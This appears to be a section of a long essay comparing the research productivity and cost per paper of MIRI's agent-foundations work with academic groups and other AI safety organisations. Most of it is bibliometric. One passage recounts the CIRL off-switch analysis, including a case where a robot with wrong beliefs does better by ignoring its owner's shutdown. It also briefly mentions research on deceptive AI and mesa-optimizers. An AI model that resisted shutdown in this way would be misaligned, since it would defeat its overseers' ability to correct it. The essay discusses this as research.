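Norway is a good place to test these claims because its universities register their publications in a shared system. *Research in Mathematics at Norwegian Universities* (Aksnes, 2012) found an average of 1.9 publications per full-time year from 2006 to 2010. The rate varied greatly by subject. At the University of Bergen it was 2.9 in reservoir mechanics, 2.4 in statistics, 1.2 in algebra and 1.0 in topology. Norway may also be a demanding benchmark, because its professors are about as productive as Italy's on average but more productive in mathematics.

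Norwegian computer scientists averaged 2.9 publications a year over the same period, about three times the top of the commenter's range. But researchers at six of nine computing departments in Agder, Bergen, Oslo and Trondheim published between 0.5 and 1 journal article a year, which does fit the range. Oslo's informatics department produced 211 journal articles in 263 person-years, or 0.8 per person-year. The commenter may have compared MIRI's conference papers with academics' journal articles, or used figures that divided credit among co-authors.

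Other samples of computer scientists give higher rates. *How Productivity and Impact Differ Across Computer Science Subareas* took 30 researchers from each subfield and counted the papers listed on their own web pages. The averages ranged from 2.5 to 7.8 papers a year, with theory below some of the most productive subfields. This method favors active researchers because the sample included only people with at least two papers in five years and a complete list online. Theorists also had fewer students than researchers in most other subfields, and the time needed to prove theorems often limits their output.

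Even the most successful mathematicians publish less. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015), 70% of 40 young mathematicians who won Sloan Fellowships and half of 22 more senior ones who won Guggenheim Fellowships had averaged two or fewer articles a year over the previous five years. The standard that Alexander attributed to su3su2u1, a couple of solid papers a year, is therefore too high for an ordinary mathematics student. It may be more reasonable in physics, which was su3su2u1's field.

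Some established researchers in fields close to MIRI's publish much faster. According to a Carnegie Mellon University faculty list, the logician Jeremy Avigad published 18 journal and conference papers in about five years, as well as a book and two online books.

The table below sets these rates beside MIRI's, using the earlier estimates of 18 researcher-years on agent foundations through 2017 and 48 through 2024.

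| Group | What counts as a paper | Papers per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2013–2017 | Journal and conference papers | 12 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.7 |
| MIRI, 2013–2017 | The same plus workshop papers and book chapters | 18 ÷ 18 = 1.0 |
| MIRI, 2013–2024 | Journal and conference papers | 13 ÷ 48 ≈ 0.3 |
| Bergen topologists | All scientific publications | 1.0 |
| Norwegian mathematicians | All scientific publications | 1.9 |
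| Norwegian computer scientists | All scientific publications | 2.9 |
| Guggenheim Fellows in mathematics | All publications | 274 ÷ (22 × 5) ≈ 2.5 |
| Avigad | Journal and conference papers | 18 ÷ 5 = 3.6 |

MIRI's early rate was between a third and a half of the Norwegian average for mathematics, and close to the rate for topology. Its rate for the whole period is far lower because MIRI kept most of its later research private.

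Two features of the academic figures pull in opposite directions. Professors teach, so their papers come from part-time research. According to Florida Atlantic University's *2023-2024 Program Review*, its mathematics professors spent 10.7 of 23.4 person-years on teaching in 2023–24, leaving 54% for research and everything else. If Norwegian mathematicians divided their time in the same way, they published

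1.9 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 3.5 papers

for each year not spent on teaching. On the other hand, Aksnes left doctoral students out of the person-years but counted the papers they wrote with staff. If each member of staff worked with one full-time student, the rate per research year would be

1.9 ÷ (0.54 + 1) ≈ 1.2 papers.

The same calculation for topology gives 0.65, almost exactly MIRI's early rate. So MIRI's early output may have been normal for pure mathematics with few students, or as little as a fifth of the Norwegian average.

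In all these figures, a group gets full credit for a paper even if most of its authors work elsewhere. Fractional credit would lower every group's rate but might not change the comparison much, because both MIRI and the universities often work with outsiders.

Averages also make the typical academic look more productive than they are. Olejniczak, Savage and Wheeler (2022), in *The Rhythms of Scholarly Publication*, found that the mean number of publications is more than twice the median in some fields, because a few people publish a great deal. They recommend using the median. The first seven mathematics professors in Florida State University's *Table 6* published 0, 0, 2, 3, 11, 14 and 32 articles between 2014 and 2017, which gives a mean of 2.2 a year but a median of only 0.75. Seven people are a very small sample, but whether MIRI's researchers published as much as professors could depend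 on which measure is used.

These benchmarks all come from 2023 or earlier. AI systems can now write mathematics papers in large numbers, so a paper count from late 2026 partly measures how much computing a group can buy and would be a poor standard for judging what MIRI's researchers did a decade earlier.

### University groups with similar questions

Marcus Hutter's research at the Australian National University (ANU) is among the academic work most similar to agent foundations. *HomePage of Marcus Hutter* describes its subject as a mathematical, top-down theory of AI. The theory combines a general method of prediction that favors simple explanations with a theory of how to make a series of decisions. Like logical induction, it describes an ideal reasoner and leaves the question of how to build a practical one for later.

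The Future of Life Institute's *The Control Problem for Universal AI* records a recommended grant of $276,000 for Hutter to study how people could control such an agent. The institute is a nonprofit that funds AI safety research. MIRI's agent foundations work from 2013 to 2017 cost about $480,000 per journal or conference paper, so Hutter's project at ANU would have cost less per paper if it had produced just one. Even if the university had contributed twice as much as the grant, bringing the total to $828,000, the project would have needed only two papers to cost less per paper than MIRI's work.

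Hutter now works at Google DeepMind and holds an honorary post at ANU, so counting all his recent papers as the product of university grants would credit those grants with research that DeepMind paid for.

Ordinary public grants are also small by MIRI's standards. The Australian Research Council's Discovery Projects grants pay A$30,000 to A$500,000 a year for up to five years (Australian Government, 2024). The Australian National University won 41 of them in one round, across many disciplines, according to its *ANU researchers awarded more than $29 million in ARC Discovery Projects funding*. They averaged about A$0.7 million, or roughly US$460,000 at 65 US cents to the Australian dollar. At US$340,000 per researcher-year, MIRI would have spent that much on one researcher in about 16 months.

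One grant from the same program, worth A$506,574 over three years (about US$110,000 a year), went to research on AI risk (Australian Research Council, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, 2021). Small grants also matter to pure mathematics elsewhere. The Research Council of Norway's *Evaluation of Mathematics, ICT and Technology in Norway 2023-2024* (2025) concluded that foundational mathematics depends more on small and medium-sized grants than on large grants for research centers.

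The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University is closer to MIRI in size and subject. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, its director, Vincent Conitzer, lists the lab's research interests, including how to base game theory on decision theory, what an agent should believe about its own place in the world, and "open-source game theory". This last subject covers players that can read each other's code, such as FairBot.

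FOCAL began with unusually large grants for a university theory group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* reports $500,000 from the foundation and $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The foundation's grant covered 2021 to 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024).

Caspar Oesterheld, FOCAL's assistant director, published at least six papers at three leading AI conferences from 2023 to 2025, when he was a doctoral student, according to ML Anthology's *Oesterheld, Caspar*. One of them, written with Emery Cooper and Conitzer, is about programs that cooperate by simulating each other, the main alternative to FairBot's method. Six is a minimum for the lab's output because it counts only one member's papers. If these six were the lab's entire output and it had already spent all $3.5 million, each would have cost about $583,000. Papers by other members would reduce that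 figure, as would any unspent money.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has also funded smaller theory projects, including a $123,682 grant to Joseph Halpern at Cornell University for work from 2023 to 2025 on what it means for an agent, or a group of agents, to intend something. That amount would have funded one MIRI researcher for about four months. But MIRI's budget had to cover its researchers' pay, while Halpern's grant almost certainly did not have to cover his whole salary.

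### Adding what universities pay

A university usually pays its professors' salaries for the academic year and provides their offices, while grants pay for extras such as students, travel and some of the professors' time. A nonprofit like MIRI has to cover all its costs with donations. Comparing grants with MIRI's budget therefore makes academic research look much cheaper than it is.

The seven professors at Florida State show how much this can matter. One published 14 articles without spending any grant money, so by the usual calculation those articles were free. Another published 11 and spent $114,393, or about $10,400 per article. Together, the seven spent $1.14 million in grants and published 62 articles:

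$1.14 million ÷ 62 ≈ $18,400 each.

The full cost includes the professors' own time. Suppose that each costs the university $200,000 a year in salary, benefits, office space and administration, and that 54% of this pays for research, as at Florida Atlantic. Over four years, the seven cost

7 × 4 × $200,000 × 54% ≈ $3.02 million.

Adding the grants gives

($3.02 million + $1.14 million) ÷ 62 ≈ $67,000 per article,

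nearly four times the first figure. This includes the professors who published nothing, just as MIRI's average includes projects that failed.

The estimate depends on the assumed $200,000, but no plausible figure brings it close to MIRI's cost. If each professor cost $300,000 a year and had a doctoral student who cost the university $50,000, an article would cost about $114,000. Leaving out the most prolific professor, who wrote more than half of the articles, raises the original estimate from $67,000 to about $92,000. The estimate may be slightly too high, because the grant figures cover five fiscal years but the articles cover only four calendar years, and because professors spend some of the remaining 54% of their time on committees.

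The same conversion for FOCAL adds half of Conitzer's time. At MIRI's cost of $340,000 per researcher-year, five years would add $850,000:

($3.5 million + $0.85 million) ÷ 6 ≈ $725,000 per paper.

This figure is higher than MIRI's $480,000 per paper for 2013 to 2017 but lower than its $1.27 million per paper for the whole period. It is probably well above the lab's real cost per paper because it counts only one member's papers. A well-funded university lab can therefore look as expensive as MIRI if an evaluator compares all of its funding with only part of its output.

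The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose that a university had paid MIRI's researchers and administrators and provided its offices. In MIRI's 2020 budget, only about 8% of spending was for other things. If the share was similar from 2013 to 2017, a grant would have had to cover about

$5.8 million × 8% ≈ $0.46 million,

or about $39,000 for each of the 12 journal and conference papers. This exaggerates the saving, since real grants often pay for junior researchers. But the change from $480,000 to $39,000 comes entirely from who pays the bills.

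When full costs are counted for both groups, a journal or conference paper from MIRI's most productive period cost about four to seven times as much as an article by the Florida State professors. Counting every technical report and preprint on MIRI's list lowers its cost to $120,000 per paper, which is much closer to the professors' figure, but a fair comparison would then also have to include the professors' unpublished drafts and notes.

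### Papers, citations and use

Alexander reported that some of MIRI's supporters argued its low output was partly a sign of good priorities. They thought a physics institute of MIRI's size could probably produce ten times as many papers and citations, because academics have to aim for both and may spend much of their time formatting papers, resubmitting them and adding what editors want. MIRI's donors did not require this, the supporters argued, so it could concentrate on making progress. Alexander had some sympathy with this argument, having spent weeks on the paperwork for a psychiatric study that should have taken about two hours.

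The critic, su3su2u1, replied that the supporters had misunderstood the complaint. MIRI wanted AI researchers to take up its ideas, and citations are more direct evidence of whether they have than endorsements from famous scientists. In su3su2u1's view, an important paper doesn't need a huge number of citations, but a paper with only one or two can't be important, because importance depends on whether people use the ideas. MIRI had done very badly by this measure. One of su3su2u1's own physics papers had more citations than all of MIRI's papers in peer-reviewed journals combined, and many of MIRI's citations came from its allies at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

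There is some evidence that publishing many papers is a poor sign of influence. In the study of computer science subfields, those whose researchers published most tended to have fewer citations for a typical paper (rank correlation −0.63). This is consistent with researchers in some fields dividing their work into many small papers, but doesn't prove that they do. It also doesn't directly support MIRI's case, since publishing little doesn't guarantee citations.

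Defenders also argued that MIRI worked in a tiny field, where few people could cite it. Alexander compared the field to research on a psychiatric screening test, where three or four teams mostly cite one another. The computer science study found no significant link between a subfield's size and its citation rate, which is some evidence against this argument. But the subfields it examined averaged thousands of researchers. A field with four or five research groups could still be too small to generate many citations, however good its work.

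Citations also take time to accumulate, especially in pure mathematics. Bergen's number theorists published seven journal articles from 2006 to 2009 that together had only two citations by the end of 2010. The topologists' nine articles had 12. An evaluator who applied su3su2u1's threshold at that point would have dismissed most of this work. But abstract mathematics can attract citations quickly. A group in Trondheim that published mainly in algebra journals had 332 citations for 44 articles over the same period, including 85 for a single article.

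Citations also miss some of the ways people use agent foundations. Olejniczak and colleagues point out that most bibliographic databases leave out blogs and software. MIRI's researchers published much of their later theory on forums, so a standard search would miss both the posts and any discussion of them there. FOCAL's work on programs that read each other's code shows that academics find one of MIRI's questions worth studying, but a reader would have to look at how each paper uses MIRI's answers to know whether academics rely on them.

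Formal publication has value besides prestige. Ilya Shpitser, commenting on Alexander's post, called it silly to measure output by the number of papers, because this encourages people to publish the smallest possible pieces. But he also considered a mathematical result "half-baked" until someone had written it up for peer review, since the writing often reveals serious problems. A research mathematician agreed, adding that a surprising number of proofs fail when someone tries to turn the sketch into a finished document. This is a reason to give less credit to the 24 reports, drafts and notes among MIRI's 56 papers.

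The American Mathematical Society advises evaluators to consider the quality of a mathematician's publications ahead of their rate. Norway's recent evaluation took a similar approach, with 15 expert panels judging 248 research groups. The international committee of scientists that wrote the national report found that publication and citation statistics largely agreed with the expert committees' judgments. The agreement is weaker evidence for the statistics than it seems, because the experts had access to them. MIRI's closest equivalent to this kind of expert evaluation is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review.

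## How does the record compare with other AI safety organizations?

MIRI's published work looks expensive compared with that of other AI safety groups. From 2019 to 2021, MIRI spent about $2.3 million for each piece of work that a yearly reviewer of the field chose to discuss, while a university center in Berkeley spent about $175,000. The gap narrows to about seven to one if we exclude MIRI's spending on other research and the work it produced. How much the remaining gap matters depends on whether a theorem and an experiment should count as the same kind of output.

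### Six years of reviews

At first there was little to compare MIRI with. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, it was the only nonprofit doing technical safety research at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. Google DeepMind probably had the second-largest technical group, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers.

The longest-running comparison is by Larks, the pseudonymous reviewer who was torn over MIRI's secrecy in 2018. Each year from 2016 to 2021, Larks read what safety groups had published and compared it with their budgets. Larks relied on judgment rather than a formula, and in 2017 admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science."

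Some of the reviewer's rules affect the results. The reviews concentrate on papers, partly because credit for growing public interest in AI risk is hard to assign. In 2016 the reviewer asked whether other researchers would have written a paper anyway, and gave most of the credit for joint work to the first author's organization. The reviewer counted an author with two affiliations toward the safety group ahead of the university, which favors nonprofits. The reviewer had been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends at many of the groups, and did not check all the proofs.

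MIRI did well at first. Larks endorsed it in 2016, largely because of logical induction. In 2017 Larks called its work a "long-shot bet" on MIRI's view of the problem, but thought that anyone who accepted that view would find MIRI "basically irreplaceable".

The 2017 review also shows how much an assessment of MIRI's output can depend on whether forum posts count. The reviewer thought that three of the six agent foundations papers MIRI listed that year, the short paper on logical induction and the two on functional decision theory, were mainly clearer versions of earlier work. MIRI considered its forum posts a major achievement of the year, including some that posed and solved a problem about agents that model each other, but the reviewer decided not to count them until MIRI had turned them into papers. By that rule, 2017 was a weak year compared with 2016. The reviewer acknowledged that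 anyone who counted the posts would find MIRI much more productive, and possibly speeding up.

Different funders also credited logical induction in different years. Open Philanthropy increased its support in 2017 because of a new review of the theorem. The reviewer had already given MIRI credit for it in 2016 and would not do so again.

After MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, the reviewer stopped donating to it.

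| Year | Judgment of MIRI | Where the reviewer planned to give |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Groundbreaking in the past, but disclosed too little to justify a donation | CHAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, individual researchers |
| 2019 | The same, with a budget that was already quite large | CHAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Ought, the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2020 | Good people and strong public work, but too little evidence for such a large group | CHAI, the Long-Term Future Fund, probably the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
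| 2021 | Still very hard to evaluate, and had about five years of reserves | The Long-Term Future Fund |

The reviewer published these decisions in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. By 2021 the reviewer had many conflicts of interest and asked readers not to treat the choice as a recommendation.

The change in 2018 is weak evidence that MIRI's research had become worse. The reviewer still admired the little that MIRI released, and gave almost no weight to MIRI's admission that 2019 had gone more slowly than expected, because groups differ so much in how optimistically they describe themselves. The reviewer did see one sign of harm from isolation. Two academic philosophers had criticized functional decision theory in 2019. The reviewer thought their main objections failed, but they showed convincingly that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of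 the academic work they were arguing against.

### MIRI, CHAI and GCRI

The two groups the reviewer supported in both 2018 and 2019 were much smaller than MIRI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Its researchers mostly use machine learning to study how an AI system could work out what people want. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, writes about policy and strategy for several kinds of disaster, including those caused by AI. In 2019 MIRI spent about $6.0 million, CHAI $2.0 million and GCRI $0.25 million.

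The reviewer described each group's most relevant work of the year individually. Dividing a group's spending by its number of items gives a rough cost per piece of work that an informed outsider thought worth discussing. The table takes MIRI's spending from its tax filings and the other two groups' spending from figures they gave the reviewer.

| Group | Spending, 2019–2021 | Items discussed | Spending per item |
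|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 6.05 + 7.72 + 6.81 = $20.6M | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 | $2.3M |
| CHAI | 2.00 + 1.65 + 1.25 = $4.9M | 6 + 10 + 12 = 28 | $175,000 |
| GCRI | 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.42 = $0.97M | 3 + 4 + 6 = 13 | $74,000 |

By this measure an item from MIRI cost 13 times as much as one from CHAI. But most of MIRI's money in these years went to other research or to work it never released. On the middle estimate, agent foundations received a quarter of it, or about $5.1 million. The reviewer labeled four of MIRI's nine items as agent foundations, which gives

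$5.1 million ÷ 4 ≈ $1.3 million each,

or about seven times CHAI's figure. One of the four is "Risks from Learned Optimization", which arguably belongs to machine learning. Leaving it out raises the cost to $1.7 million.

CHAI's budget probably leaves out much of what its professors cost, since universities usually pay their salaries. Doubling its spending to allow for this would raise its cost per item to $350,000, still about a quarter of MIRI's. Counting all of CHAI's output may require an equally large adjustment downward. The reviewer warned that CHAI published far more than the reviews could cover, while the reviews would include everything from a group that produced a single report.

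The items are a strange mixture. CHAI's include a new edition of a standard AI textbook and two books for general readers. GCRI's include a statement on the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and MIRI's include an announcement offering prize money for a set of training data. A different reader would have chosen a different list, and MIRI has only nine items, so adding or removing two or three would change its average a lot.

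Comparisons of cost per person can mislead because they depend on how staff are counted. A reader of the 2019 review divided MIRI's $6 million by 18 staff to get $333,000 each, which he or she thought was high. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it had 30 staff, which makes it $200,000 each. Eight of them had joined during the year, so the true average was between the two figures.

Credit is also hard to divide when groups build on each other's work. CHAI researchers had argued that a robot would accept being switched off if it was uncertain what people wanted. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance that it will do 10 points of damage. Going ahead regardless is worth

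(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 points.

If the robot instead lets its owner press the off switch whenever the plan is bad, it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, so it has a reason not to disable the switch.

Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", which MIRI counted among its 2017 papers, examined what happens if the robot's beliefs are badly wrong. If its designers left out the possibility that its plan is harmful, the robot is certain that the plan will gain 10 points. If the owner presses the switch by mistake 1% of the time, obeying it would reduce the expected gain to 9.9, so the robot does better by ignoring it. The reviewer was not fully persuaded, because a robot that knew its owner rarely made mistakes should have taken the press as strong evidence that something was wrong. Any count of papers would list this exchange as separate work from two groups, although Carey's paper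 depended on CHAI's for its subject.

### Counting citations

In 2020, researchers Riedel and Deibel compiled a database of about 360 AI safety papers published since 2016. They gave fractional credit for joint papers, which matters for a group with few papers. One of the two MIRI items in the 2019 review, "Risks from Learned Optimization", also had authors from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and OpenAI. If MIRI gets a third of the credit for it, MIRI's total for the year falls to 1.33 items and the cost per item rises from $3.0 million to $4.5 million.

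CHAI ranked second in the database by citations to technical safety papers, and MIRI ranked third. In strategy and policy research, FHI ranked first. Although GCRI spent only $117,000 in 2017, it ranked second in that category, ahead of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

A ranking does not give the size of the difference, but it sets a limit. MIRI spent $17.4 million from 2018 to 2020 and CHAI spent $5.1 million. If CHAI had at least as many citations as MIRI, then for each dollar it had at least

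17.4 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 3.4 times as many.

If only agent foundations spending is counted, MIRI spent less than CHAI in those years ($4.7 million versus $5.1 million). MIRI would then have more citations per dollar if it had more than about 92% as many citations as CHAI, but the ranking does not show whether it did. This comparison favors MIRI because it includes citations to MIRI's other research but not the cost of that research. Both comparisons are rough because the citations also cover papers from 2016 and 2017.

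Riedel and Deibel cautioned that their database could not include MIRI's unpublished work, so it is a poor guide to how productive MIRI's researchers were after 2018. Citations also favor CHAI, whatever the quality of its work, because many more people write papers about machine learning than about the logic of self-reference.

### What conference counts leave out

Agent foundations makes up a tiny part of the safety research at the main machine learning conferences. In a 2026 study of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, researchers labeled 27 of 2,328 safety papers (1.2%) as agent foundations and 657 (28%) as interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI systems.

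The number of papers alone doesn't measure productivity. If 24 times as many people work on interpretability, the two fields produce the same number of papers per researcher, and if 100 times as many do, agent foundations produces more. Interpretability researchers also need expensive computing, so comparing papers per dollar could give a different result.

Theory of this kind is also unlikely to appear at these conferences. The solution to the grain of truth problem, the short paper on logical induction and CORAL's recent theorems all appeared at more specialized conferences. A count limited to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS omits them, though specialists in the relevant subjects reviewed each one.

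Counting conference papers also misses work that researchers never submit to a conference. Of the nine MIRI items in the 2019 to 2021 reviews, six were forum posts, transcripts or announcements, and the paper on finite factored sets was a preprint. Interpretability researchers also post work online, but they have more reason to submit it to these conferences because many of the people they want to reach will see it there.

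Labels can also hide a paper's purpose. In 2021 researchers from FHI and DeepMind described a program that learns by imitating a teacher and asks for help when its plausible models of the teacher disagree. They explained in a forum post that the work was about "mesa-optimizers", systems that arise during training and pursue goals of their own, but the term never appeared in the paper. The reviewer suspected it might have been left out because of academic referees, and thought the omission made the paper's importance much harder to see. Anyone who classified the paper from its text alone could easily put it in the wrong category.

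For these reasons, 1.2% underestimates agent foundations' share of safety research, but the corrected share would probably still be small. Even in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which does include forum posts, agent foundations and ARC account for only about 4% of the links (35 of 800).

### Groups that test AI systems

Some of the larger safety nonprofits now sell or give away work that is quite different from theorems. METR, for example, measures what AI systems can do without human help, such as how long a software task they can complete. It spent $8.2 million in 2024, compared with MIRI's $6.5 million. At that rate, METR would spend as much in two years as MIRI spent on agent foundations from 2013 to 2024, based on the middle estimate.

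METR mainly produces tests and measurements, which AI companies and governments can use soon after they appear. This makes their value easier to check than that of a theorem. Once a 2024 model has been replaced, however, measurements of it are mostly of historical interest, so METR has to keep paying for new ones. A correct proof about logical inductors may never be used, but it will never need to be redone.

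Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, runs experiments on existing models to find ways of using AI systems safely even if they are trying to deceive their users. Buck Shlegeris moved there after working on MIRI's unpublished research. In one of its first projects, announced in 2021, Redwood tried to train a story-writing model never to describe anyone being injured. The project required computing time and people to label thousands of pieces of text. If MIRI's software work helped train someone who later did useful work at Redwood, neither group's accounts would show it.

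An experimental group has to pay for computing and often for human testers, while theorists have few such costs, so its budget buys fewer researcher-years than the same amount would at MIRI. Its accounts can also leave out real costs. AI companies have given METR free access to models and computing credits, which lower its spending just as university-paid salaries lower CHAI's.

### Should theory and experiments share a yardstick?

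FHI and MIRI reached results at different speeds, which is one reason to judge them separately. In 2017, FHI researchers tested a way for a human overseer to stop a learning program from making disastrous moves in Atari games, and reported in the same paper that it would not scale to harder problems. MIRI began its software research that year and took until the end of 2020 to conclude that it had largely failed. An evaluator comparing the two groups after twelve months would see a finished result only from FHI.

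Another reason is that a donation only makes a difference if the work would not have happened without it. The reviewer thought that companies and universities would deal with many safety problems in ordinary machine learning for their own reasons, while almost nobody outside MIRI would have written MIRI's papers. This can be put into the cost calculation. Suppose there was only a 10% chance that someone else would have produced each of MIRI's agent foundations items. The cost of each item that would not otherwise exist is then

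$1.3 million ÷ 0.9 ≈ $1.4 million.

CHAI's items would cost as much only if others would have done about 88% of them anyway ($175,000 ÷ 0.12 ≈ $1.4 million). That is possible for some kinds of research but seems high for CHAI as a whole. The reviewer conceded in 2016 that mainstream researchers could have taken up safety problems in machine learning but generally hadn't. MIRI was also easier to replace than it seemed in 2017, since several small groups and former employees have continued the theory without it.

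A donor with $10,000 still has to compare a theorem with an experiment, because giving the money to one group means withholding it from the other. The reviewer faced this problem in 2018, admitted not knowing how to weigh research on present-day systems against research on hypothetical ones, and donated anyway. Refusing to compare theory with experiments would also protect weak theory from criticism, since any disappointing year could be explained by the difficulty of the subject.

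Research areas can be compared by their expected usefulness as well as by the number of papers they produce. In 2020 Andrew Critch, formerly a researcher at MIRI, compared them by how much they would help humanity survive advanced AI. Critch rated agent foundations as not very useful for this and was much more positive about the study of how people and robots interact. A reviewer who had thought of agent foundations as central to the problem found the analysis detailed and sophisticated. The ranking rests on personal judgment, as any such ranking must, but it puts theory and experiment on the same scale, and Critch gives reasons that a theorist can dispute.

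Occasionally an experiment can test a theory directly. In 2019 Carey, by then at FHI, extended Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the best few percent of ordinary actions, and tested them on plausible real-life problems. The quantilizers did a decent job of avoiding the damage that comes from pursuing a flawed goal too hard, but in some cases they did worse than a program that just imitated people, which needs no theory of quantilizers. The reviewer called the paper excellent and listed it under FHI, so MIRI received no credit for Taylor's idea in that year's comparison.

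Past output is also only part of a donor's decision. By 2020 the reviewer thought that much of the best research came from organizations that would gain little from another donation, including DeepMind and OpenAI. One reader counted only four groups, of the 17 in that year's review, that were publicly asking for money, although staff at some of the others replied that they could use it. At the end of 2021, CHAI had about $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for six years at its planned rate of spending, and MIRI had about $30 million. When the reviewer asked the groups which other organization they would most like to see funded, the clear favorite was the Long-Term Future Fund. It makes small grants to individuals and projects, including some of the independent theorists who now work on agent foundations.
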